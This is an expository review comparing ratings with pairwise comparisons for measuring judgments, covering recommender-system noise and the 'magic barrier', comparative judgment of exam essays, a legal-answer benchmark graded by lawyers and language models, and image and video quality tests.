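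Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that people rated fairly consistently across different scales, but that their ratings moved toward the predicted rating the website showed them. Two ratings of a film may therefore agree partly because the user saw the same prediction both times.

### The magic barrier

By the early 2000s, new recommender algorithms had stopped improving much on older ones. In *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues (2004) observed that many researchers were reporting an average error of 0.73 on a five-point scale for films. They speculated that recommenders were approaching a "magic barrier", where the natural variability of ratings prevents further progress, and cited Hill and colleagues' experiment as support.

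Hill and colleagues' experiment suggests that natural noise sets a much lower barrier than an average error of 0.73. They found a reliability of 0.83, so random error makes up 17% of the variance in ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the error has a standard deviation of 0.41 stars, and a perfect recommender would miss by about 0.33 stars on average.

Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Users and Noise*, turned the idea into a formula, which Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive in more detail. A rating $r_{ui}$ by user $u$ of film $i$ is the user's expected rating $\mu_{ui}$ plus a random error with an average of zero:

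$$r_{ui} = \mu_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

The best possible recommender predicts $\mu_{ui}$ every time, so its only errors are the user's own. The magic barrier is the size of those errors:

$$B = \sqrt{\sum_{u,i} p(u,i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{ui})}$$

Here $p(u,i)$ is the chance that a rating picked from the data is user $u$'s rating of film $i$. The barrier is a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more than they do in a plain average.

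To estimate $B$, the analyst asks users to rate the same films several times. For each user and film, the analyst calculates how far the ratings are from their own average, squares those distances and averages them. The barrier is the square root of the mean of these averages over all users and films. In this example, three users rate two films twice:

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Estimated barrier | Corrected barrier |
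|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 4, then 4 | 2, then 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | 3, then 4 | 5, then 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gus | 5, then 3 | 2, then 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| All three | | | 0.65 | 0.91 |

Finn's ratings are each half a star from their average, and Gus's are each a full star from theirs. The average of the six squared distances (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1) is 0.42, and its square root is 0.65.

This estimate is too low because it measures error from the average of a user's two ratings, which is usually closer to those ratings than the user's true expected rating is. On average, it captures only half of the error variance. Doubling the variance corrects this and raises the group's barrier to 0.91. The root-mean-square difference between the two sessions is 1.29, which is too high as a barrier because both ratings contain error. Anyone comparing barriers across studies needs to know which of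 these three quantities each study reports.

Said and Bellogín describe the estimate for Moviepilot, a commercial film site with a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In spring 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had already rated. The researchers paired each old rating with the new opinion and applied the procedure above, so the result is likely to be too low by a factor of about 1.4. Users could also skip films and may have skipped the ones they felt unsure about, which would lower the estimate too. But some of the original ratings may have been old enough for tastes to have changed, which would raise it.

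When a recommender's total error is close to the barrier set by noise in the ratings, even a large improvement in its predictions barely changes the measured error. This is because the square of the total error is the sum of the squares of the recommender's own error and the noise. Suppose the barrier is 0.9 and the total error is 1.0. The recommender's predictions then differ from users' expected ratings by 0.44. If developers halve that difference to 0.22, the total error falls only to 0.93.

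### What counts as noise?

The formula for the barrier treats each user as having one expected rating for each film, and all other variation as chance. A recommender with more information could therefore do better than the barrier. If Finn rates films a star higher at weekends, a program that uses the day of the week can predict some of the variation that the formula counts as error. Said and Bellogín list changing tastes, mood and social influence among the causes of inconsistency, and a program might detect some of these.

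The barrier also assumes that predictions don't affect ratings, but Cosley and colleagues found that they do. If users move a fifth of the way toward the prediction they see, every error shrinks by a fifth, even though the predictions are no better. A site that shows its predictions before people rate may therefore overestimate their accuracy.

Sometimes there may be no expected rating to discover. Hoeffler and Ariely describe a soon-to-be parent choosing a first baby stroller. The parent notices that some strollers are heavier, but doesn't know whether to prefer a heavy one, which may be more stable, or a light one, which is easier to steer. On their account, people construct such preferences when someone asks, and the preferences settle with experience. If this parent gave two different answers, they wouldn't be errors around a fixed opinion. Asking for a comparison doesn't avoid the problem,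 since the parent has to decide how to value weight in either format.

The barrier applies only to measures of error in predicted scores. Said and Bellogín note that researchers have been replacing these with measures of how well a recommender ranks items, partly because score-error measures treat errors about films near the top of a user's list the same as errors near the bottom. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (2021) objects more broadly that research on natural noise concentrates on accuracy in stored data, although recommenders are meant to personalise what each user sees.

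Few researchers have tested the magic barrier against repeated ratings, because these are hard to collect. Said and Bellogín had them for only one of their datasets, from Moviepilot. To find inconsistent users from only one rating per film, they proposed measuring how coherently a person rates films that share a feature, such as a genre. This coherence was correlated with users' magic barriers at Moviepilot, and recommenders made smaller errors for more coherent users there and in two public datasets. But a user who loves some comedies and hates others may hold those opinions steadily, and recommenders that relied heavily on genre would still make larger errors for that user. The results from the public datasets therefore don't distinguish unstable tastes from tastes that are hard to describe.

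Researchers can reduce the noise by asking people to rate the same items again. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used repeated ratings to clean up existing data and reported large gains in accuracy. Since re-rating every film is impractical, they also studied the effect of re-rating only some. If the errors in two sessions are independent, averaging the two sets of ratings would raise reliability from 0.83 to 0.91.

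### Do people repeat their choices more often than their ratings?

Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011) found in *Comparisons Instead of Ratings* that users' comparisons were almost 20% more stable over time than their ratings. A companion paper, *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011), gives the interval as fifteen days. Across their user studies, more than 200 participants rated or compared films and television series, and they could declare two items equal.

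Having fewer possible answers makes comparisons look more stable, just as it does with agreement between judges. The table below shows by how much, assuming that a user's impressions correlate at 0.83 between sessions in every case. It also assumes that the user gives each of five ratings equally often and, where ties are allowed, calls 20% of pairs ties.

| Format | Same answer twice | Expected by chance | Kappa |
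|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, five points | 49% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Comparison with ties | 69% | 36% | 0.51 |
| Forced choice | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |

Counting identical answers makes comparisons with ties look 40% more stable than ratings, even though the user's perception is the same in both formats. A 20% advantage in identical answers would therefore be smaller than the number of options alone can produce. It would be much more convincing if the measure allowed for the different numbers of options. Unweighted kappa doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores how far a rating moved.

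Turning each person's ratings into choices between pairs, as in a fair test of agreement between judges, would let the analyst count repeated answers in the same way for both formats. Suppose Finn is in a better mood in the second session and gives every film one more star. All his ratings have changed, but the order of the films hasn't. Counting identical ratings would exaggerate his inconsistency, and looking at the order instead would remove much of the apparent advantage of comparisons.

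Like agreement between judges, the consistency of one person's choices also depends on which pairs are compared, because almost everyone will repeat a choice between a favourite film and one they hated.

Ties seem to be the least reliable part of users' comparisons. When users preferred one film to another in a comparison, their ratings agreed 92.5% of the time. When they called two films equal, they had given them equal ratings only 42.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues also looked for circular answers, or cycles. In one experiment with three-minute sessions, fewer than half of the users produced any, and most of those who did had only one or two. Most cycles included at least one tie.

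A cycle with ties can come from stable opinions. Suppose a user calls two films equal whenever they differ by less than one point, and three films have qualities of 5, 5.7 and 6.4. The user will say that the first equals the second and the second equals the third, but that the third is better than the first. These answers contain a cycle by Jones and colleagues' definition, but the user could give the same answers a month later. Removing the conflicting answers, one of the remedies Jones and colleagues suggest, would throw away correct information.

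Jones and colleagues argue that comparisons adapt to how finely each person distinguishes films. When they arranged each user's choices into levels, some users needed three and others needed nine, with a median of five. In their view, a five-point scale adds noise to the ratings of someone who sees three levels, and forces someone who sees nine to give the same rating to films they don't like equally. However, the number of levels also depends on how many pairs a person compared and which ones, because a long chain of preferences takes many comparisons to build.

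Later work on comparisons contains more arguments than repeat tests. *Ratings are Overrated* (2015) argues against using ratings to measure people's experience of computer systems, and presents evidence that ranks are more consistent and less affected by question order. Fageot and colleagues suggest that comparisons may prompt more careful thought. Users can easily rate a climate denialist's post as harmful and a climate scientist's talk as reliable, but must think harder to decide which of two good explanations of climate change a site should recommend.

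Fageot and colleagues describe comparisons as potentially more demanding than ratings, while Jones and colleagues' participants found comparisons easier and less effort but felt that ratings gave them more control. The difference may be due to the material, since people can compare two films they remember from the titles alone but would have to read two unfamiliar articles first.

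## Do experts judging long written work do better when they compare?

Researchers in education have spent three decades developing *comparative judgment*, even though each comparison requires examiners to read two essays. Examiners see pairs of students' scripts and say which is better, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a score for each script.

The usual alternative is marking, in which one examiner awards each script points from a detailed scheme. A scheme for GCSE English, an exam that students in England take at about 16, describes four levels of spelling and sentence structure, each covering four marks, and six levels of content and organisation. Examiners who compare scripts get looser instructions. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, told theirs that they could rely on gut instinct and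 didn't have to justify their choices.

### Scale separation reliability

Studies of comparative judgment usually report *scale separation reliability*:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\sigma_v^2 - \text{MSE}}{\sigma_v^2}$$

Here $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the scripts' fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a variance of 4 and each has a standard error of 1, the SSR is 0.75. The SSR is reliability as defined earlier, but it describes the final scores, not single judgments. The standard errors come from the model, so the calculation never compares one judge's answers with another's.

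Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, made that check by splitting each of 26 panels of judges in half and correlating the scores from the two halves. They concluded that the SSR can be used in place of this correlation, but their test was lenient because it treated a difference of up to 0.3 as small. They also found that the correlation matched both the SSR of the whole panel and that of each half. The two matches can't both be exact, because if two halves correlate at 0.67, the whole panel should have a reliability of 0.80. An SSR of 0.80 therefore suggests that another panel of the same size would rank the work in a similar order, but it doesn't mean that two examiners would usually agree.

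A later meta-analysis by the same group covered 49 assessments and found that it took 10 to 14 comparisons per script to reach an SSR of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also advised researchers to aim for 0.80 instead of 0.70. Together, these two recommendations are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that ten comparisons are barely enough to reach 0.70.

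### How adaptive pairing inflates the figure

Comparing a very good essay with a very bad one provides little information, so some software pairs essays whose scores so far are similar. Reported reliabilities for this method, called *adaptive* comparative judgment, are very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

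However, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliability values above 0.80 from random data. Suppose the judges flip coins. After a few rounds, some essays have won every time by luck. If the software paired essays at random, the lucky ones would lose half of their next comparisons, and their lead would shrink. Adaptive software instead pairs them mostly with other lucky essays. They still lose half the time, but the model gives high scores to essays that win half their comparisons against apparently strong opponents. Their false lead therefore remains, while the standard errors shrink as comparisons accumulate.

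The same thing happens with real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reported an SSR of 0.97 for adaptive pairing, 0.82 when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, and 0.70 in a separate study without adaptive pairing. Yet the scores from the non-adaptive study correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which describes successful trials of the method, also traces the problem to the adaptive part of the algorithm.

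### Is it the comparing that helps?

Steedle and Ferrara's *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (2016) tested pairwise comparisons against scores from a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria. A comparison took 94 seconds on average, and a rubric score took 119. The comparisons also correlated slightly better with a multiple-choice writing test than the rubric scores did. But it took about nine judgments per essay to raise reliability above 0.80. If each comparison counts as a judgment of both essays, that is about 7 minutes of judging per essay, three and a half times as long as one rubric score.

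Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked whether the advantage of comparative judgement comes from comparing or from collecting so many judgments. They had 150 GCSE essays that 17 examiners had marked and 16 other examiners had compared in random pairs. For each comparison, they inferred a second choice from the marks that one marker had given both essays, picking the essay with the higher mark and breaking ties at random. They then fitted scores in the same way to the real and the inferred choices, and correlated both sets of scores with the students' other results.

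| Scores from | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with English coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 min | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner | 7 min | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 min | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 23.5 min | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Choices inferred from marks | 94 min | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Choices inferred from the examiners' separate marks were about as good as their actual choices, so seeing two essays together didn't improve their decisions. A comparison took 3.5 minutes, while marking two essays took about 14. But two adjusted marks per essay were at least as good as more than 13 comparisons and took less time overall.

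The marking times are rough because they come from a questionnaire. The markers were also new to this exam paper, while the judges who compared had marked it before, which should have favoured the comparisons. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies of comparative judgment without the statistical model and found that raw scores were less reliable and valid in about a fifth of cases.

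Benton and Walland later tested a faster kind of marking, in which examiners choose only a level for content (0 to 6) and one for technical accuracy (0 to 4), which are added together. Fifteen experienced examiners took part, ten of whom gave these quick ratings. They judged a different set of 150 essays in each format, so that nobody would work faster because they had already read an essay. A quick rating took 3.13 minutes, a comparison 3.65 and a detailed mark 8.92. The last column below shows the correlation with the student's mark for a similar essay in another exam.

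| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Quick ratings | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ranking in packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Comparisons needed almost twice as much time as quick ratings to reach a correlation of 0.71. The differences in correlation between the three new methods weren't statistically significant, and the reliabilities were calculated with different formulas. Even so, the result fits the earlier calculation that ratings can give better estimates than comparisons on the same budget.

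### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

Exam essays have no correct ranking, so researchers have to check scores against other marks. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created answers with an intended ranking. The 30 tasks came from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and finding the contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They generated 50 answers for each task at each level.

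The 51 practising lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched format after every task. Each task had its own rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, which awarded points for required content and deducted them for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

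| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level wins | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |

For the first row, Yang and colleagues converted each lawyer's rubric scores into choices, counting a tie as half a win. As in the fair test described earlier, this removes any difference in harshness between lawyers. The gap of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6.

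The gap between the rank correlations looks much larger because they describe pooled judgments. About 17 lawyers judged each task in each format. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 will choose it 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will choose it 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a 13-point gap to 29 points. The actual pooled results were similar, with comparisons putting 91% of pairs of levels in the intended order and rubrics putting 57%.

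A rank correlation over three levels is also a coarse measure. Apart from ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. When Yang and colleagues split the data into faster and slower evaluations, the correlation for comparisons fell to 0.70 and 0.72, although the win rates were 64.9% and 70.8%. The correlation fell because each group had fewer judgments to pool, not because the lawyers had become worse at judging. Adding more lawyers won't necessarily improve the rubrics' correlation in the same way. If a rubric doesn't reward the qualities that separate the levels, its average scores will still put them in the wrong order, however many lawyers use it.

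Lawyers matched the majority of their colleagues on 66.2% of comparisons. This is almost the same as the higher level's win rate because the majority usually preferred the higher level. Two lawyers chose the same level 55.3% of the time, and they would have done so about 56% of the time if each had a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level on every task. They shared a general preference for the higher level, but there is no sign that they agreed on when the lower level was better. They usually saw different answers from the same level, and the comparisons had only three cases of overlap, so the study can't show whether lawyers agree more about the same answers when they compare them than when they rate them.

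### Longer answers

In 99.3% of pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the length difference reversed. The researchers kept the excellent answer and generated a longer version of the other. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the other had 600, the new version had about 1,400.

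The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that length adds $L$ percentage points when the excellent answer is longer and subtracts the same amount when it is shorter, while everything else adds $Q$:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Then $L$ is 13.3 and $Q$ is 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance (95% interval about 44% to 94%). With length balanced, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. But nobody repeated the rubric scoring with reversed lengths, so the rubrics' small advantage over chance may also depend on length.

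Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and a rewritten answer may have improved as it grew. Benton and Gallacher found that comparisons favoured long exam essays no more than marking did. Still, the lawyers' speed suggests that some of them skimmed. At the reading speed Benton and Gallacher cite, about 300 words a minute, 1.92 minutes is enough to read about 580 words, and in half of the pairs the difference in length alone was more than that. Lawyers could save some time, though, because each answer appeared in two comparisons.

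The intended order is open to question because it comes from prompts. The prompts varied all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. They may also have left stylistic clues to the level. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less, though the junior group had only three lawyers. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may not have valued what the prompts added.

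### Checklists and overall ratings

The rubrics broke each answer into separate criteria, and most of these didn't distinguish between levels. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate answers criterion by criterion, the two received equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, but most of those concerned completeness, so an answer with deeper analysis or better judgment could easily earn no extra points.

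No lawyer gave an answer a single overall rating, such as 5 out of 7. The study therefore shows that overall comparisons recovered the intended order better than these checklists did, but not how much of the difference came from comparing answers and how much from judging them as a whole. The quick ratings that Walland and Benton tested are closer to an overall rating, and they performed well against comparisons. Checklists also show a developer which requirements an answer missed, which a choice between two answers doesn't.

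### The automated graders

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight language models, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing. These are the win rates for five of them:

| Grader | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
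| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than chance partly because of the deductions. It awarded more points to better answers (an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 from the lowest level to the highest) but also deducted more from them (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The totals were nearly the same, with the excellent answers lowest. Without deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. For the lawyers' scores, removing deductions raised this figure only from 57% to 63%.

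A high win rate is weak evidence that a model is a good judge of legal work, because a program that always chose the longer answer would score 99.3%. GPT-5.4-mini's rankings matched the lawyers' better when both compared answers (a correlation of 0.61) than when both used rubrics (0.24). But surface features such as word count and the number of headings also predicted its choices better (0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than the lawyers' (0.67) or GPT-5.4's (0.57).

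## Are comparisons more reliable than scores for images and video?

Engineers who want to know how much compression, noise or blur damages a picture can collect comparisons quickly. A viewer can take in two versions of a photograph within seconds, whereas an examiner has to read two essays before comparing them. Ratings are still the most popular method, according to *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (2023), which also cites several studies that found comparisons more reliable.

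### How the tests work

In the simplest rating test, each viewer sees one picture at a time and rates it excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. The analyst converts these ratings to numbers from 5 to 1 and averages them over the viewers to get the picture's *mean opinion score*. Some tests also show the undistorted original, so the analyst can subtract each viewer's score for the distorted version from their score for the original. This removes the viewer's general tendency to score high or low.

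The International Telecommunication Union publishes the standard procedures, ITU-R BT.500 for broadcast television and ITU-T P.910 for multimedia such as streamed video. The software company Fora Soft notes that in 2024 P.910 absorbed P.913, the source of the offset correction described earlier.

BT.500 includes a rule for removing unreliable viewers. The analyst counts how many of each viewer's scores are more than two standard deviations from the average, and removes the viewer if these make up more than 5% of their scores and are split fairly evenly between too high and too low. The rule therefore removes erratic viewers but keeps those who are consistently harsh.

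The rule can't fix the scale's limited range. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) points out that a viewer who has rated one picture "bad", the lowest category, can't rate a worse one any lower.

In a paired comparison test, viewers pick the better of two versions, and large tests need a way to choose which pairs to show. Engineers at X, then called Twitter, calculated that comparing every pair from 30 ten-second video samples would take each viewer over eight hours. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduced the number of trials to that of a rating test. Other researchers use the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs versions randomly at first and later matches those with similar numbers of wins.

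### Four methods on the same photographs

*Comparison of Four Subjective Methods for Image Quality Assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested two rating methods and two comparison methods on ten photographs. Each photograph had six altered versions, three with different levels of JPEG 2000 compression and three with different amounts of unsharp masking, a filter that sharpens edges. Seventeen people did the two rating tests, one with single pictures and one that also showed the original. Eleven people did the two comparison tests, a forced choice between two pictures and a version in which they also used a slider to show how much better the chosen picture was. Everyone did each of their tests three times on different days. In the comparison tests, a sorting program used the viewer's earlier answers to choose the next pair.

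| Method | Photographs finished in 30 minutes | Repeats to detect a larger difference | Repeats to detect a smaller difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 32 | 38 | 66 |
| Rating with original | 17 | 27 | 36 |
| Forced choice | 63 | 26 | 29 |
| Choice with slider | 40 | 26 | 48 |

The second column assumes six versions of each photograph and a pace that 80% of viewers could keep up, about 8 seconds per single rating. The last two columns show how many times viewers would have to judge all the versions of a typical photograph to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two neighbouring levels of compression. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 62 minutes of viewing with single ratings and about 14 minutes with forced choices.

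However, the statistic behind these numbers favours comparisons. It divides the gap between two versions' average scores by the spread of a single version's scores. In the forced-choice test, a version's score was its rank. When two neighbours swap places, one rises as the other falls, so the gap between them varies more than either rank does. In the rating tests, the score was the difference from the viewer's rating of the original. An error in the rating of the original widens the spread of every version's scores but doesn't change the gap between two versions. At worst, forced choice would need four times as many repeats as the table gives, and single ratings would need no more than it gives. Forced choice would then take about 55 minutes in total and single ratings about 62.

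The two formats also had different viewers, so the viewers may account for some of the difference. All four methods ranked the versions in almost the same order. The slider was no better than a simple choice, which fits Guest and colleagues' finding that people are poor at reporting the size of a difference. Mantiuk and colleagues caution that single ratings may work better when the differences are easier to see.

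### How much noisier are ratings?

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, estimated the noise differently. They fitted one set of quality scores to both ratings and comparisons of the same material, and used the fit to estimate how much noisier people's impressions were when they rated than when they compared. They did this for TID2013, a collection of over 3,000 distorted photographs, and for 60 compressed high-dynamic-range videos, which have very bright and very dark areas.

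| | Photographs | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in ratings, relative to comparisons | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Seconds per rating | 7.7 | 16.1 |
| Seconds per comparison | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| Relative noise above which comparisons win | 0.83 | 1.05 |

The last row uses these times in the earlier break-even calculation for large sets of similar items. Comparisons win in both cases, but for the photographs they win only because they are faster. If the two formats took equally long, the break-even point would be 1.25 and the result would be a tie. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest running a small pilot and choosing comparisons if the relative noise is above 1, but that rule doesn't account for the time each format takes or the information lost by recording only a winner.

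Their formula has no separate term for how harsh or generous each viewer is, so some of the noise they found in ratings may be offsets that an analyst could subtract. The result is also specific to pictures. When they reanalysed Shah and colleagues' tasks with known answers, ratings were noisier than comparisons only for piano notes.

### Comparing versions of different pictures

Most paired tests compare only versions of the same picture. Suppose viewers compare compressed copies of a portrait with one another, and do the same for a landscape. The analyst can calculate the differences in quality within each group, but can't tell how the portraits compare with the landscapes. The worst portrait could be better than the best landscape. Counting wins hides this problem, because the best version of each picture gets a high count even if it looks bad.

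One solution is to give both originals a score of 0, but errors then add up along the chains of comparisons that lead back to them. The other is to ask viewers which has better quality, a particular portrait or a particular landscape.

Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this with the 60 videos, compressed versions of five originals. Fifteen people rated each video from 0 to 100 while it was shown beside its original, and viewers compared pairs of videos in three more tests. The researchers converted the choices into scores with Thurstone's Case V, setting the unit so that 75% of viewers pick the better of two videos that are one unit apart. They call this unit a *just-objectionable difference* rather than the more usual just-noticeable difference, because people can easily tell a blurred picture from a noisy one and still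 find them equally bad.

For versions of the same original video, the comparison scores and the ratings followed nearly a straight line, but the slope differed between originals. One unit on the comparison scale corresponded to 5.6 rating points for a video of a market and 9.4 for one of a bistro. Across all the videos, the correlation between the comparison scores and the ratings was 0.925. When Zerman and colleagues added comparisons between different originals, the slopes ranged only from 6.5 to 8.4 and the correlation rose to 0.979.

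More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The correlation of 0.925 already included a similar number of extra comparisons between versions of the same original, and it was 0.934 without them. Comparisons across originals also gave narrower confidence intervals than the extra comparisons within the same original for 17 of the 20 combinations of original and compression level.

Converting viewers' choices into scores also mattered. Scores from the first comparison test had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings, while simple counts of wins had a correlation of 0.80. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, since viewers didn't see every pair and the researchers used a rule to fill in the missing votes.

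Viewers may find it harder to compare a portrait with a landscape than two portraits, which would violate Case V's assumption of equal spreads. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this with ten people and found no significant difference in noise between the two kinds of comparison, though such a small test could easily have missed one. They also added 15,000 comparisons to TID2013, many of them between different photographs, because the original comparisons had left the photographs in unconnected groups. The resulting scores correlated at 0.90 with ratings. The largest differences were for a few of the worst pictures, which scored even lower in the comparisons than expected from their ratings. The lower limit of the rating scale may explain this, but comparison scores are also uncertain at the extremes.

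### When every viewer picks the same winner

If 15 viewers all choose A over B, a small gap between them is unlikely, but the result sets no upper limit on the gap. Under Case V, the chance of a unanimous result is 1% if the true gap is 1 unit, 25% if it is 2, 72% if it is 3 and 95% if it is 4. The chance keeps rising towards 100% as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

To get a finite score, the analyst has to add an assumption. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) uses a *prior*, which treats very extreme scores as unlikely before any viewer has answered. Zerman and colleagues used this software, which can handle unanimous pairs. In the example with 15 viewers, the prior in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' 2019 paper would give a gap of between 2 and 3 units. That number depends as much on the prior as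 on the viewers' answers, which would have been the same if B had been far worse.

Choosing better pairs can avoid much of this. If A always beats B, viewers can compare each with a picture of intermediate quality, and they are more likely to disagree about those pairs. Ratings don't have this problem, because a viewer can call one picture excellent and the other poor. Mantiuk and colleagues suggest skipping the conversion and reporting the chance that a viewer would prefer one version to another.

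### Captions and paintings

Two studies from February 2026 tested both formats on judgments that depend more on meaning or taste. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well each of ten captions fitted its image. They also made ten comparisons between captions of different images and ten between two captions of the same image. The researchers turned each person's ratings into choices and dropped the ties.

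| | Ratings | Comparisons, different images | Comparisons, same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Average quality gap within a pair | 1.39 | 2.57 | 1.16 |
| Seconds per answer | 10.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The quality gap is the difference between two captions' average scores in the dataset they came from. For ratings, it covers all 45 pairs of the ten captions. Comparisons between different images were much easier than same-image ones, so their 95% result is weak evidence in favor of comparisons. The same-image comparisons are a fairer test. Their gaps were slightly smaller than those in the rating task, and dropping ties helped the ratings by removing over a quarter of each person's pairs on average.

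But the sample is tiny, with eight people each judging ten comparisons. If one person disagrees with an otherwise unanimous answer, agreement falls by 2.5 percentage points, so two such answers could account for the gap between 85% and 90%. The time saved also depends on one person. Without the slowest rater, ratings take 9.0 seconds on average, and the two kinds of comparison take 8.9 and 9.1 seconds.

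In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to judge how beautiful paintings were and how much they liked them. Each person rated ten paintings from 1 to 10 and compared ten pairs. The researchers excluded two people whose answers barely varied. A comparison took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating took 27.3, so comparisons took 60% less time. The reduction was larger for paintings of recognisable scenes (74%) than for abstract ones (45%).

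The comparisons were faster, but the five remaining raters agreed less when they made them. These are the averages over all ten pairs of raters, calculated from the individual figures in the paper, again with tied ratings dropped:

| Judgment | Agreement, ratings | Agreement, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, beauty | 69% | 60% |
| Abstract, liking | 68% | 60% |
| Recognisable scenes, beauty | 85% | 44% |
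| Recognisable scenes, liking | 69% | 44% |

Two of the five people went against this pattern for abstract paintings, agreeing more with the others when they compared the paintings for beauty than when they rated them. Bethi and colleagues conclude that neither format is better for everyone, but they still recommend comparisons for large datasets because they save time. However, if agreement on comparisons is close to the 50% expected by chance, collecting more of them in the same time won't help much in learning a shared standard of beauty.

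It may not be that low, because each figure for comparisons comes from only five pairs of paintings. Two people who agree on 70% of pairs in the long run would have a 47% chance of agreeing on three or fewer out of five. Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, which favoured comparisons, is much stronger evidence because each specialist compared about 600 pairs.

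## Which format detects differences between text and dialogue systems?

Developers of translation systems and chatbots usually want to know which of two systems is better, but they can judge only a sample of each system's output. A format is more *sensitive* if it needs fewer judgments to show a significant difference between two systems, meaning one too large to attribute to chance. Sedoc and Ungar (2020) complain in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that chatbot tests often need "an exorbitant number of comparisons".

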